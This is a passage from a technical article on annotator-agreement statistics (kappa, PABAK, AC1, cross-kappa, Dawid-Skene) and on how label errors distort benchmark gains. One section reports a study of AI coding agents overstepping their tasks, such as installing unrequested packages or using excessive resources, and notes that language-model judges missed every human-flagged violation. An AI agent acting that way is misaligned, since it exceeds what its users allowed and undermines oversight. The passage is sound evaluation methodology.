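The term with *q* reflects real differences between passages, and *e*(1 − *e*) reflects annotators' mistakes. As a category becomes rare, the first term shrinks while the second stays the same, so kappa falls. If annotators mislabel 5% of passages, kappa is 0.73 when 20% of passages truly belong to the category and 0.14 when 1% do.

In the most skewed case, where all raters give the same answer every time, kappa is undefined because chance agreement is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a study in which eight people rated 20 observations per checklist item, found five such items and could not report kappa for them, even though they had the highest agreement. On another item, the raters agreed 97% of the time, but Fleiss's kappa was 0.027.

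### Annotators who use the categories at different rates

Cohen's kappa can also rise for a bad reason. Di Eugenio and Glass imagine two coders who read 100 uses of the word "Okay" and decide whether each one accepts a proposal or merely acknowledges it. In one version, the coders choose "accept" 55 and 60 times. In another, they choose it 75 and 40 times. They agree on 65 uses in both versions, yet kappa is 0.29 for the coders with similar habits and 0.36 for those with different habits. The different habits lower the chance agreement that kappa subtracts. Scott's pi is 0.28 both times. (The article prints kappas of 0.27 and 0.418, but its counts don't produce them.)

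Even a small difference between kappa and pi can determine whether a result meets a threshold. In another of their examples, the same labels give a kappa of 0.672 and a pi of 0.663, which fall on either side of the popular 0.67 cut-off.

Di Eugenio and Glass nevertheless prefer Cohen's kappa for most dialogue work, while Craggs and Wood accept only coefficients with pooled rates, such as pi. For judging a gain, the table of counts is more useful than either coefficient. If the coders who chose "accept" 75% and 40% of the time had labelled a benchmark, the share of "accept" in the gold labels would depend on whose labels the builders used, and a model that leaned towards "accept" would score very differently on the two sets.

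### Whether a low kappa on skewed data is a fault

In a 1990 medical article, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described high agreement with low kappa as a paradox. Researchers still cite the article when their own kappa is low. Di Eugenio and Glass share the complaint. In their most extreme example, two coders both choose "accept" for 90 of 100 uses of "Okay" and disagree on the other ten, which gives a kappa of about −0.05. Di Eugenio and Glass would like to conclude that the coders agree substantially, and they list this result among kappa's "unpleasant behaviors".

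Craggs and Wood point out that the coders in the same table never agreed that an "Okay" was an acknowledgement. There is no evidence that they can tell the two uses apart, as the coding scheme requires. *Reliability and Measurement Error*, a textbook chapter, gives a similar medical example. Two radiologists each call 5 of 200 X-rays abnormal, with no overlap, and still agree on 95% of the films. Observers who know that an abnormality is rare can agree almost perfectly by hardly ever reporting it.

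For a benchmark, the answer to this dispute depends on how the benchmark scores models. If the first of the annotators with 5% errors supplies the gold labels for 1,000 passages, about 50 of those labels are wrong whether yes is common or rare. If the benchmark reports accuracy, each wrong label can change the gain by the same amount in both cases, so the drop in kappa from 0.81 to 0.45 exaggerates the difference in label quality.

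Benchmarks with a rare category often report a different measure, such as the share of true positives that a model finds. In the balanced case, the gold labels contain 500 yeses, of which 25 are wrong. When only 5% of the passages are true positives, the gold labels contain 95 yeses, of which about 48 are wrong. About half of the items that determine the score are then mislabelled, so a kappa of 0.45 is a reasonable warning.

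### PABAK, AC1 and agreement on each category

Several statisticians have tried to repair kappa by changing its chance term. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, in 1993. For two categories it sets chance agreement at 0.5 regardless of the data:

$$\text{PABAK} = \frac{P_o - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2P_o - 1$$

On the skewed table, PABAK is 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.80, the same as on the balanced one. Its baseline for chance agreement is two people tossing fair coins, even if nobody labelling this material would say yes half the time. It is also just the observed agreement rescaled, so it adds no information. Di Eugenio and Glass recommend reporting it beside Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi. Craggs and Wood reply that using three metrics for one property suggests a lack of confidence in all of them.

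AC1, which Kilem Gwet introduced in 2008, assumes that annotators know the answer to most items and guess only on the rest. When they guess, they pick each category equally often, so two guesses match half the time. Gwet estimates how often guessing happens from how evenly the annotators use the categories. With $\bar{p}$ as the average share of yes labels, the estimate is $4\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, and chance agreement is half of that:

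$$P_e = 2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) \qquad\qquad \text{AC1} = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

On the skewed table, $\bar{p}$ is 0.10, chance agreement is 0.18, and AC1 is 0.72 / 0.82 = 0.88, compared with 0.80 on the balanced table. AC1 rises as the categories become more lopsided, while kappa falls, because the AC1 formula assumes that a lopsided split means annotators rarely guess. That may be true of careful annotators, but people who cannot recognise the rare category, and so almost never use it, also produce a lopsided split.

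A more direct remedy is to report agreement separately for each category, as Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested in a companion article. If *a* is the number of items that both annotators label yes, *d* the number that both label no, and *b* and *c* the two kinds of disagreement, then

$$\text{agreement on yes} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c} \qquad\qquad \text{agreement on no} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}$$

Agreement on yes is the chance that when one annotator says yes, the other does too, averaged over both annotators' yes labels. Di Eugenio and Glass object that reporting agreement for each category produces too many numbers to give a general picture. That's a fair complaint about a scheme with a dozen categories, but a yes/no benchmark needs only two numbers, one for yes and one for no.

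| | Balanced example | Skewed example | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.03 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on yes | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Agreement on no | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

When abnormal films are rare, PABAK and AC1 can show excellent agreement between radiologists who never found the same abnormal film, so neither should be used alone if the rare category matters.

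PABAK and AC1 are more defensible when the common category is the one the researchers care about. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, needed 200 pairs of equally good answers to test whether language models prefer answers with citations. Two people checked the pairs and agreed on 92.0% of them. Zhao and colleagues reported a PABAK of 0.840 and an AC1 of 0.918 instead of kappa because the labels were skewed. In 183 of the 184 agreements, both annotators judged the answers equally good. This is decent evidence that most of the pairs were equally good, but hardly any evidence that the annotators would have spotted the ones that weren't.

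### Rare violations by coding agents

Skewed categories are very common in safety evaluations because these often count events that should almost never happen. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI coding agents overstep their task, for instance by installing packages nobody asked for. Language models judge some of the violations, so the researchers had three annotators label 200 agent runs and compared the models' judgments with the annotators' majority vote.

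Needless changes to the computing environment and excessive use of resources were both rare violations. For each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the human label on 98.0% of runs, but its kappa was −0.01. Gemini-3-Flash, which the researchers chose as their main judge, agreed on 92.5% and 93.5% of runs, with kappas of −0.01 and −0.02. Its kappa was much higher, at 0.85, on whether the agent had read the right files, where it agreed on 96.5% of runs.

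Do and colleagues attribute the values near zero largely to the prevalence paradox. Skew does explain how kappa can be so low when agreement is so high, but the numbers also show that Claude missed every violation the annotators flagged in these categories. Agreement of 98.0% on 200 runs leaves four disagreements. If Claude and the annotators had both flagged even one of the same runs, kappa would have been above 0.3. Kappa was negative, so they flagged no runs in common, and each flagged at least one. The annotators therefore flagged between one and three runs in each category, and Claude missed them all. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the annotators on at least 98.5% of the runs.

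If a new agent then appeared to commit fewer environment violations than an old one, the 98% would be no reason to believe it.

### Comparing with a second group of annotators

Wong and colleagues would drop the fixed bands. In their view, the bands suited a time when two graduate students labelled balanced material using detailed guidelines, and they are too strict for crowd workers with varied backgrounds and subjective questions. Agreement coefficients run from 0.2 to 0.4 in work they cite on toxic comments. More than 80% of the values for emotions in faces are below 0.6. A low value might reflect poor guidelines, careless workers, rare categories or a truly ambiguous question, and a universal scale cannot distinguish these causes.

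Their alternative is to have a second group label the same items and to compare the groups. Because the items are identical, their difficulty and the balance of categories no longer get in the way so much. The researcher computes agreement within each group as usual and then computes a cross-kappa between them:

$$\kappa_x = 1 - \frac{d_o}{d_e}$$

$d_o$ is the share of label pairs that differ, among all pairs with one label from each group for the same item. $d_e$ is the same share among all cross-group pairs, including those whose labels belong to different items. With one label per item in each group, the result is ordinary Cohen's kappa.

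Cross-kappa will be low if either group is inconsistent, even when the groups see the items in the same way. Wong and colleagues therefore also divide it by the geometric mean of the two within-group values:

$$\text{normalised } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x}{\sqrt{\kappa_1 \kappa_2}}$$

Here $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the agreement within each group. A normalised value of 1 means that members of different groups agree as well as members of the same group do. The correction has the same form as Spearman's formula for correlations.

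They tried this on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, from crowd workers in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. Three of the results show how much a within-group figure can leave out:

| Emotion | Cities | Within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
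| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

The fixed bands would rate contentment in Kuala Lumpur above sadness in either of the other cities. But sadness labels carry over from Mexico City to Budapest, while workers in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur had no discernible agreement about contentment. On awe, the workers barely agreed with anyone, and people in the other city were not much worse company than their own neighbours. (With within-city values this small, the normalised figure is probably fragile.)

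Most datasets have only one group of annotators, so Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted people, such as domain experts, relabel a random subset, with at least two labels per item. If the crowd workers agree with each other far more than the experts do, the workers may have colluded or the guidelines may have oversimplified the task. If the workers agree far less, the guidelines may be vague, some workers may be unqualified, or the workers may be a more diverse group.

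Two groups can have similar internal agreement and still apply the labels differently. Suppose the two annotators in the worked example are crowd workers with a kappa of 0.80, and two experts who relabel some of the passages reach 0.85. If cross-kappa is only 0.60, the normalised value is 0.60 / √(0.80 × 0.85) = 0.73. On a balanced task, a worker and an expert would disagree on about 20% of passages, twice the rate between the two workers. The workers' 0.80 would then partly reflect a reading of "support" that the experts don't share.

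The method requires a second round of labelling, and Wong and colleagues concede that nobody has worked out how cross-kappa behaves in large samples or with very rare categories. They suggest using a bootstrap for confidence intervals.

### What to report

Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, a tutorial for psychologists, observes that many studies leave out what a reader needs to interpret their agreement figures. For two annotators and a yes/no question, the missing information fits in a few lines. The skewed example could read:

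- Both annotators said yes to 50 passages and no to 850. The first alone said yes to 50, and the second alone said yes to 50.
- Yes made up 10% of each annotator's labels.
- Agreement was 0.90 overall, 0.50 on yes and 0.94 on no.
- Cohen's kappa was 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.54.

The four counts matter most because a reader can compute all the other figures from them. The per-category figures should cover the categories that the benchmark scores. Reidsma and Carletta note that when researchers report a classifier's performance on a particular class, the relevant reliability is that of the same class.

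The interval is more than twice as wide as the balanced example's 0.76 to 0.84, although both come from 1,000 double-labelled passages. Kappa now depends mostly on the 150 passages that at least one annotator labelled yes. With only 100 double-labelled passages and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.73, which overlaps four of Landis and Koch's six bands.

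## From an agreement score to an error rate in the labels

Anyone judging the 2.5-point gain needs to know how many of the 1,000 gold labels are wrong. The two annotators disagreed on 100 items. If each passage either supports its claim or doesn't, exactly one of the two labels on each of those items is wrong, which makes 100 errors. But the gold labels come from the first annotator alone, who may have made all of those errors or none. The annotators may also have agreed on a wrong answer for some of the other 900 items.

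Converting kappa into a label error rate requires an assumption about how annotators make mistakes, and two reasonable assumptions give rates that differ by a factor of about two.

### If annotators err independently

Suppose, as in the calculation of how a rare category lowers kappa, that the annotators err independently and that each has the same error rate *e* on every item. Observed agreement is then

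$$P_o = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

On a balanced yes/no task, the general formula for kappa from that calculation reduces to

$$\kappa = (1-2e)^2$$

Solving for the error rate gives *e* = (1 − √κ) / 2. For a kappa of 0.8 that is about 5.3%, or 53 wrong gold labels. About 50 of them are among the 100 disagreements, and the other three are on items that both annotators got wrong.

Under this model, adding a third annotator and taking the majority vote reduces the number of wrong labels from 53 to eight. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three err on the same item, which happens at a rate of 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³, or about 0.8%. This takes only 100 extra labels, because a third vote can change the outcome only where the first two annotators disagree.

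The shortcut from kappa works only for balanced categories. In the skewed version of the example, applying it to the kappa of 0.44 gives an error rate of about 17%, while putting the observed agreement of 90% into the first equation gives 5.3% again. When one category is rare, it's better to start from observed agreement.

The model also assumes that the two annotators are equally good. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026), a paper on training models with uncertain labels, lets each annotator have a different error rate. The two then disagree on a share *e*₁(1 − *e*₂) + *e*₂(1 − *e*₁) of the items, because they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Many pairs of error rates produce 10% disagreement: 5.3% each, 2% and 8.3%, or 0% and 10%. So even if the errors are independent, the gold labels could contain anywhere from 0 to 100 errors.

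A third annotator who labels everything can resolve this. On a balanced task, the kappa between any two annotators is (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂), so three pairwise kappas are enough to work out three error rates. For the first annotator,

$$1-2e_1 = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_{12}\,\kappa_{13}}{\kappa_{23}}}$$

where $\kappa_{12}$ is the kappa between the first and second annotators, and so on. If the third annotator had a kappa of 0.86 with the first and 0.75 with the second, the first annotator's error rate would be only about 2%.

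### If annotators guess on hard items

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman instead assume that some items are easy and the rest are hard. Annotators always agree on the easy items, but each annotator in effect flips a coin on the hard ones.

Let *s* be the share of easy items. On a balanced yes/no task, two coin flips match half the time, so observed agreement is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, and

$$\kappa = \frac{s + (1-s)/2 - 0.5}{0.5} = s$$

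Kappa is then an estimate of the share of easy items. This requires the categories to be equally common among easy and hard items, and with skewed categories, kappa can underestimate the share. A kappa of 0.8 means that 800 items are easy and 200 are hard. About 100 of the hard items show up as disagreements, and the other 100 match by chance and look the same as real agreement.

If the hard items do have correct answers, the first annotator's coin flip gives the wrong one half the time, so 100 gold labels, or 10%, are wrong, compared with 53 under independent errors. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman would instead call all 200 labels arbitrary, because in their view nobody can determine the correct label of a hard item under the current theory of the task.

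| Kappa, balanced yes/no task | Disagreements per 1,000 items | Wrong gold labels if errors are independent | Wrong gold labels if annotators guess on hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 200 | 11.3% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 150 | 8.2% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 5.3% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 2.6% | 5% |

The figure of 100 lucky matches is only an estimate, so Beigman Klebanov and Beigman also work out how high the true number might be. Let *d* be the number of disagreements and *p* the probability that the annotators match on a hard item by luck. If every total number of hard items *h* was equally likely beforehand, then

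$$P(h \mid d) \propto \binom{h}{d}\,p^{\,h-d}$$

They look for the smallest number that the true total of coin-flip items has less than a 5% chance of exceeding. With 100 disagreements and *p* = 0.5, that number is 225, so up to 125 of the 900 agreements, just under 14%, could be coin flips. The same calculation gives 15% for a real 1998 project in which two annotators classified 992 definite descriptions and disagreed on 121.

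Their other cases show how the result depends on the number of annotators:

| Annotators | Items out of 1,000 on which all agree | Kappa | Most coin flips among those items, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 900 | 0.80 | 14% |
| Two | 967 | 0.93 | 5% |
| Three | 850 | 0.80 | 7.7% |
| Five | 660 | about 0.64 | 5% |

Two annotators can disagree on only 33 items before the agreed set becomes more than 5% noise. Five annotators can disagree on 340 and still leave 660 items that are just as clean, because five people guessing between two labels all agree only one time in 16. The five annotators' kappa would be between 0.52 and 0.73, depending on how the votes split, and most likely about 0.64. A researcher using the popular 0.67 cut-off would probably have rejected this dataset and kept the one with a kappa of 0.80.

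High agreement is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for good gold labels. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, reach the same conclusion about standard agreement measures. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, says that a reliable annotation process is necessary for correct labels, though not sufficient. The two positions are compatible because Artstein is considering the usual arrangement, in which one person labels most of the data. If two people often differ, one person's labels can't all be right. The five annotators above avoid this problem by discarding a third of the items. In the worked example, the gold labels come from one person, so Artstein's condition applies.

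### Telling the two models apart

The choice between the models matters most when a project decides how to fix its labels. If errors are independent, a majority vote of three annotators reduces the number of wrong labels from 53 to eight. If annotators guess on hard items, the majority vote on those items is still right only half the time, and the number of wrong labels stays at 100.

Adding a third annotator won't reveal which case applies. Under either model, all three would agree on about 850 items and split two to one on about 150. With five annotators, the models make clearly different predictions:

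| Votes of five annotators on 1,000 items | Independent errors | Guessing on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 763 | 813 |
| Four to one | 213 | 63 |
| Three to two | 25 | 125 |

When annotators make independent mistakes, a disputed item usually has a single dissenter, whereas guessing often splits the group nearly in half. The benchmark's maintainers can check which is happening by having five annotators label a random sample of 200 items. This should produce about five three-to-two splits if the errors are independent and about 25 if the annotators guess on hard items.

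Real disagreements tend to bunch together. Artstein describes a project in which four annotators rated the coherence of a computer character's replies. Alpha was 0.79 both overall and for replies that addressed the question, but only 0.10 for replies that dodged it, which made up about half the data. In another project, two annotators marked head nods in video clips of different people, and alpha for individual clips ranged from −0.16 to 0.99. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman report that people who had marked metaphors in a text withdrew some of the marks when asked again four to eight weeks later, which looks a lot like guessing.

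This counts against equal error rates on all items, but it doesn't show that annotators choose labels as if by flipping a fair coin. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman call their model a simplification and accept that items may have several degrees of difficulty and that annotators can make mistakes on easy ones too. Most benchmarks probably have a mixture of the two patterns, so if the annotators are about equally good and don't share a misunderstanding, a kappa of 0.8 suggests that between 5% and 10% of the gold labels are wrong.

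### Testing only on the agreed items

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman propose testing models only on items where the annotators agree, and publishing an estimate of the noise that remains. In the worked example, this would remove the 100 disagreements and leave 900 items. About three of those (0.3%) would have wrong labels under independent errors, and about 50 (5.6%) under guessing. Either way, the labels are cleaner than in the full set, and a published noise estimate lets readers ask whether a lead is larger than label noise could produce by chance.

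The proposal would remove a tenth of the items and leave the easier ones, at least for people, so the benchmark would measure something narrower. Suppose that 45 of the 145 discordant items are among the 100 disagreements, and that the new model alone was right on 33 of these and the old model alone on 12. Removing them would leave the new model ahead by 52 items to 48 and reduce the gain from 2.5 points to 0.4. Perhaps the new model is better at difficult passages, which is what a buyer would care about. Or perhaps it tends to choose the same label as the first annotator when the answer is unclear. The two annotators' labels aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

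Beigman Klebanov and Beigman accept this loss. They would keep the hard items for research on the task itself and return them to the test once the theory has advanced enough to settle their labels. That seems right for a grammatical category that linguists are still defining. It's less attractive for a benchmark of medical triage, where a model will meet the hard cases whether or not their labels are settled. Reporting the gain on both sets takes almost no extra work, and a gain that holds up on the agreed items is much harder to attribute to errors in the labels.

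### Estimating each annotator's errors

When several annotators have labelled the same items, a statistical model can estimate each person's errors and use them to infer the correct labels. Most such models descend from one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It treats the true label of every item as unknown. It also gives each annotator a table of probabilities, which for a yes/no task holds how often that person says yes when the truth is yes and how often when the truth is no. The fitting proceeds in steps:

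1. Guess the true labels, for instance by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the guesses to fill in that person's table, and count how common each category is.
3. Use the tables to recalculate how probable each possible true label is for every item.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The third step is an application of Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{truth}=k \mid y_1, y_2, \ldots) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{jk}(y_j)$$

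Here $\pi_k$ is the share of items in category *k*, and $\theta_{jk}(y_j)$ is the probability that annotator *j* gives the label $y_j$ when the truth is *k*. Suppose one annotator mislabels 2% of items, two others mislabel 15%, and yes and no are equally common. If the first annotator says yes and the other two say no, the odds of yes to no are (0.98 × 0.15 × 0.15) to (0.02 × 0.85 × 0.85), or about 1.5 to 1. The model therefore assigns yes a probability of about 60%, even though the majority said no.

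Passonneau and Carpenter applied this approach to the meanings of 45 words in context, using labels from crowd workers. Each inferred gold label came with a measure of certainty, and the crowd labels cost less than half as much as labels from trained annotators. Artstein is unsure that the results are as good as trained annotators' labels. The inferred labels had a different distribution, and the argument for preferring them was mainly indirect. Passonneau and Carpenter considered the model better than the crowd's popular vote, and the trained annotators' labels were closer to the popular vote than to the model's labels. Artstein adds that the method needs many labels per item, which limits it to tasks that people can do with little training.

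The worked example has too few labels per item to estimate the annotators' error rates. Two annotators' yes/no answers give four counts with a fixed total, so only three are free to vary, but the model has five unknowns: the share of true yeses and two error rates per annotator. With three annotators there are seven free counts and seven unknowns, which is just enough to fit the model but not to test it.

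The method's assumptions need testing, because it can give wrong results with high confidence. It assumes that each item has one true label, that annotators err independently given that label, and that an annotator's error rate is the same for every item in a category. Suppose three annotators guess on 200 hard items. Their votes would follow the same pattern as independent errors at a rate of 5.3%, so the method would report that rate for each annotator. It would also give every two-to-one majority a 95% chance of being right, when the true chance is 50%.

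Other models relax some of these assumptions. Artstein mentions one that estimates each item's difficulty and another that estimates how often each annotator makes an informed judgement instead of guessing.

No model of this kind can detect an error that most annotators share. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) credits the Dawid and Skene method with separating annotators' systematic bias from random error, which is true of a bias peculiar to one annotator. But if most annotators miss the word "not" in an item, the method will infer that their label is correct and lower its accuracy estimate for anyone who noticed the word.

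### Does human agreement cap a model's score?

Many researchers hold that a model's score can't exceed the rate at which people agree with each other. On this view, the ceiling in the worked example would be 90%, and a future model's score of 93% would look like a mistake.

If annotators make errors independently, a perfect model would score higher than the rate at which two annotators agree with each other. It would match the first annotator's label whenever that annotator is right, giving it a score of 94.7%. The agreement rate is lower because errors by either annotator can cause a disagreement, while only the first annotator's errors reduce the model's score. Against a majority vote of three annotators, the perfect model would score 99.2%.

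If annotators guess on hard items, though, the ceiling is real. A perfect model would match all 800 easy labels and about half of the 200 guessed ones, for an expected score of 90%, which equals the agreement between annotators. So it is reasonable to believe in the ceiling if you think people disagree only where the gold label is arbitrary.

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for the source of the claim that systems cannot score above human agreement. They and a professional literature search service found six papers that made the claim, some by prominent researchers, but none that cited a source. They also found six papers describing 20 systems that had scored above human agreement, on tasks such as finding medical terms in clinical notes.

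These counterexamples refute a universal rule, but they don't show how often models pass the ceiling, because Boguslav and Cohen searched specifically for such cases. Some of the comparisons may also mix scales. Researchers often compare the annotators' kappa with a model's F1 score, which combines how many of its positive answers are right with how many positives it finds. Boguslav and Cohen point out that kappa and F1 are equivalent when chance agreement is practically zero, as when people mark phrases in a long text. On a balanced yes/no task, they are very different. The old model in the worked example has an accuracy of 84.0%, which is above the annotators' kappa of 0.80 but well below their raw agreement of 90%.

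In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) avoided the problem by simulating annotators and applying the same measure to them and the model. Each item had a single numerical feature, and two simulated annotators were more likely to say yes when it was higher. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 labelled items, half from each annotator, and then labelled 100 new items that both annotators had also labelled. Over 100 runs, kappa averaged 0.16 between the two annotators and 0.35 between the model and the annotators. The corresponding F1 scores were 0.58 and 0.67. The model did better because it always gave the more probable answer, while the annotators sometimes gave the less probable one.

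Richie and colleagues then varied the conditions. They gave the annotators different thresholds for saying yes, made them more consistent, hid a relevant feature from the model and made the model's answers partly random. The model beat human agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. One fairly realistic combination had a kappa of 0.61 between the annotators, slightly different thresholds and a model that lacked some of the relevant information. Different thresholds helped the model because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. The model fell short in eight combinations. It lacked a feature in all eight, and its answers were also partly random in seven. Richie and colleagues suggest that models of this kind were common in the past, which could explain why human agreement seemed to be a ceiling on model performance.

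The belief can lead people to abandon useful benchmarks. Richie and colleagues cite SimLex-999, a 2015 test of word similarity, whose labels were collected partly because models had reached human agreement on the older tests. If the ceiling wasn't real, those older tests could still have measured progress.

*Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) still states that human agreement sets a ceiling on language models' performance, based on two people's labels for six features of rituals. Models did score higher on features with higher human agreement (correlation 0.61), but a difficult task can lower both human agreement and model scores without either one limiting the other. On singing, the two people had a kappa of 0.92, yet the models' average F1 was only 0.57, so something other than human disagreement was lowering the models' scores.

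In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of how research papers describe their annotators, people gave exactly the same answer 79.2% of the time and the best language model reached 79.9%. In a more direct comparison, one model's exact agreement (74.8%) was lower than the human figure, but its alpha was slightly higher (0.602, against 0.585 for humans), so whether a model has passed human agreement can depend on the statistic.

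Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, go further and use human agreement to show that a model is more accurate than the average annotator. Their argument compares two limits:

- The average annotator's accuracy is at most about the square root of the average agreement between pairs. For 90% agreement, this is 94.9%. The limit assumes that when one annotator is right about an item, another is at least as likely as usual to be right about it.
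- The model's true accuracy is at least its score against the combined human labels. This assumes that where a gold label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the error.

If the model's score is above the annotators' limit, the model is better than the average annotator. Xu and colleagues found such models on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Five people labelled each of its 10,000 test items. Their limit was 87.9%, and a model called SemBERT scored 91.9%. On SST-2, a smaller test of sentiment, the limit was 93.9% and the best model scored 97.1%, but Xu and colleagues were only 62% confident in that result.

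Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on two tasks with known answers, in which crowd workers picked out the most common colour or shape in an image. The assumptions held there but might not hold for a language task, where a model trained on human labels can learn to repeat human mistakes. The researchers recommend checking a small set of items whose correct labels are known.

### When a score above human agreement is suspicious

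*Counting on Consensus* similarly notes that models used as evaluators can match or exceed human reliability but may also reproduce systematic biases. A score above human agreement could therefore come from a model that is more accurate than the annotators or from one that has picked up their errors.

If errors are independent, only 947 of the gold labels in the worked example are correct, so a model that scores 97% must have matched at least 23 wrong ones. It may have seen the test labels during training or learned the first annotator's habits from other data. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite a 2008 study by Reidsma and op den Akker in which a classifier trained on one annotator's labels agreed much better with that annotator's test labels than with another's.

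If both annotators are equally good, a model that has learned neither one's habits should agree with the first annotator on about 50 of the 100 items the two annotators labeled differently, give or take ten. A model that agrees with the first annotator on 80 is probably imitating that person, unless the first annotator is much better than the second. Having a third person label those 100 items would help to decide between these explanations.

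*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can score above human agreement even when it agrees with the annotators less than they agree with each other. The benchmark asks which dictionary sense of a word a sentence uses. Three lexicographers independently labelled the most contested items, and on the 307 that remained in the benchmark their average pairwise kappa was 0.60. With so many possible senses, chance agreement is close to zero, so this means two lexicographers agreed on about 60% of the items on average. GPT-5.5 scored 66.1% on the same items, but its kappa with the individual lexicographers was only 0.54. Its score was higher because each gold label was a sense that at least two of the three lexicographers had chosen, and such a label is more stable than one person's opinion.

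Philippov and colleagues scored the answers of 11 systems against the original labels and then against two successively corrected versions. SANDWiCH, a specialised system for this task, came first on the original labels with 86.6%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 85.4%. On the final version, GPT-5.5 rose to 95.6% and SANDWiCH fell to 85.2%. SANDWiCH was the only system to lose points, which suggests that part of its original lead came from matching wrong labels. The last round of corrections covered only items on which versions of GPT-5.5 had disputed the label, so it may have favoured language models. But SANDWiCH had already lost half a point in the first round, which other researchers had carried out years earlier.

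Language models can share errors with each other as well as with annotators. After Philippov and colleagues merged senses with nearly the same meaning, three leading models had an average kappa of 0.93 with one another on the contested items, compared with 0.81 between models and lexicographers. Philippov and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign of shared biases, not of correctness. For example, when labeling "negotiation" in a sentence that mentions a "180-page negotiation text", all three lexicographers chose the activity of negotiating, while all three models chose the sense meaning a discussion. The old gold label was also the discussion sense, so the old benchmark marked the models correct.

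## Testing the gain when label errors are random

The 2.5-point gain was measured against gold labels, of which between 5% and 10% are probably wrong. Label errors are simplest to analyse when they are random, meaning unrelated to how either model answers. On average, random errors make a real gain look smaller and don't produce a gain where none exists. They also make a real gain harder to distinguish from luck. Errors that a model can reproduce need other checks.

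### How random errors shrink a gain

Suppose a model gives the true answer on a share *t* of yes/no items, and a share *e* of the gold labels is wrong. Where the label is correct, the model earns the point by being right. Where the label is wrong, the model earns the point by being wrong. Its expected score is therefore

$$s = t(1-e) + (1-t)e = e + (1-2e)\,t$$

The *e* on its own is the same for both models, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other:

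$$s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}} = (1-2e)\,(t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}})$$

If the annotators err independently, *e* is 5.3% and the factor is 0.894. The observed gain of 2.5 points then corresponds to a true gain of about 2.8 points, from 88.0% to 90.8%.

If the annotators guess on hard items, 10% of the labels are wrong and the factor is 0.8. The true gain would be about 3.1 points if the new model's advantage is as large on hard items as on easy ones. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) derives an equivalent formula. If every model scores at the same chance rate on a share *K* of the items, the true difference is the observed difference divided by 1 − *K*, so the better model still scores higher in expectation.

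Wrong labels do less damage when items have more answer options. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the general result for *c* options, where a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other *c* − 1. A correct answer loses its point with probability *e*, and an incorrect one gains a point with probability *e*/(*c* − 1), so

$$\text{observed gain} = \left(1 - \frac{c\,e}{c-1}\right) \times \text{true gain}$$

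If 5.3% of labels are wrong, a true gain of 2.8 points appears as 2.5 points on two-option items and 2.6 on four-option items. Toner and Storkey checked the formula by training a neural network on images of handwritten digits with 36% random label noise. After each round of training, the accuracies on noisy and clean labels fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

The factor is positive as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong on yes/no items, or fewer than three-quarters on four-option items. Below those error rates, a true gain of zero gives an expected observed gain of zero, and a positive true gain gives a positive expected observed gain.

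All of this assumes that the errors don't concentrate where one model is better. Suppose the new model is truly right on 40 more hard items than the old one and 15 fewer easy items, for a net gain of 25. If the hard items have coin-flip labels, its advantage there would vanish on average, and it would appear to be 15 items behind. Toner and Storkey prove that only errors spread evenly over all items and all wrong options preserve the order of every possible set of models. Uneven errors still preserve the order of a given set of models if they are symmetric between categories and uncorrelated with those models' answers.

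In their experiments, when uneven noise swapped 42% of labels, the decision tree that scored best on the noisy labels was 18% less accurate on clean ones than the best available tree. But for neural networks, using noisy labels to choose when to stop training worked about as well as using clean ones in 93% of settings, even with uneven noise. This is encouraging, but the test compared successive versions of one network, which probably differ less in their mistakes than two rival models do.

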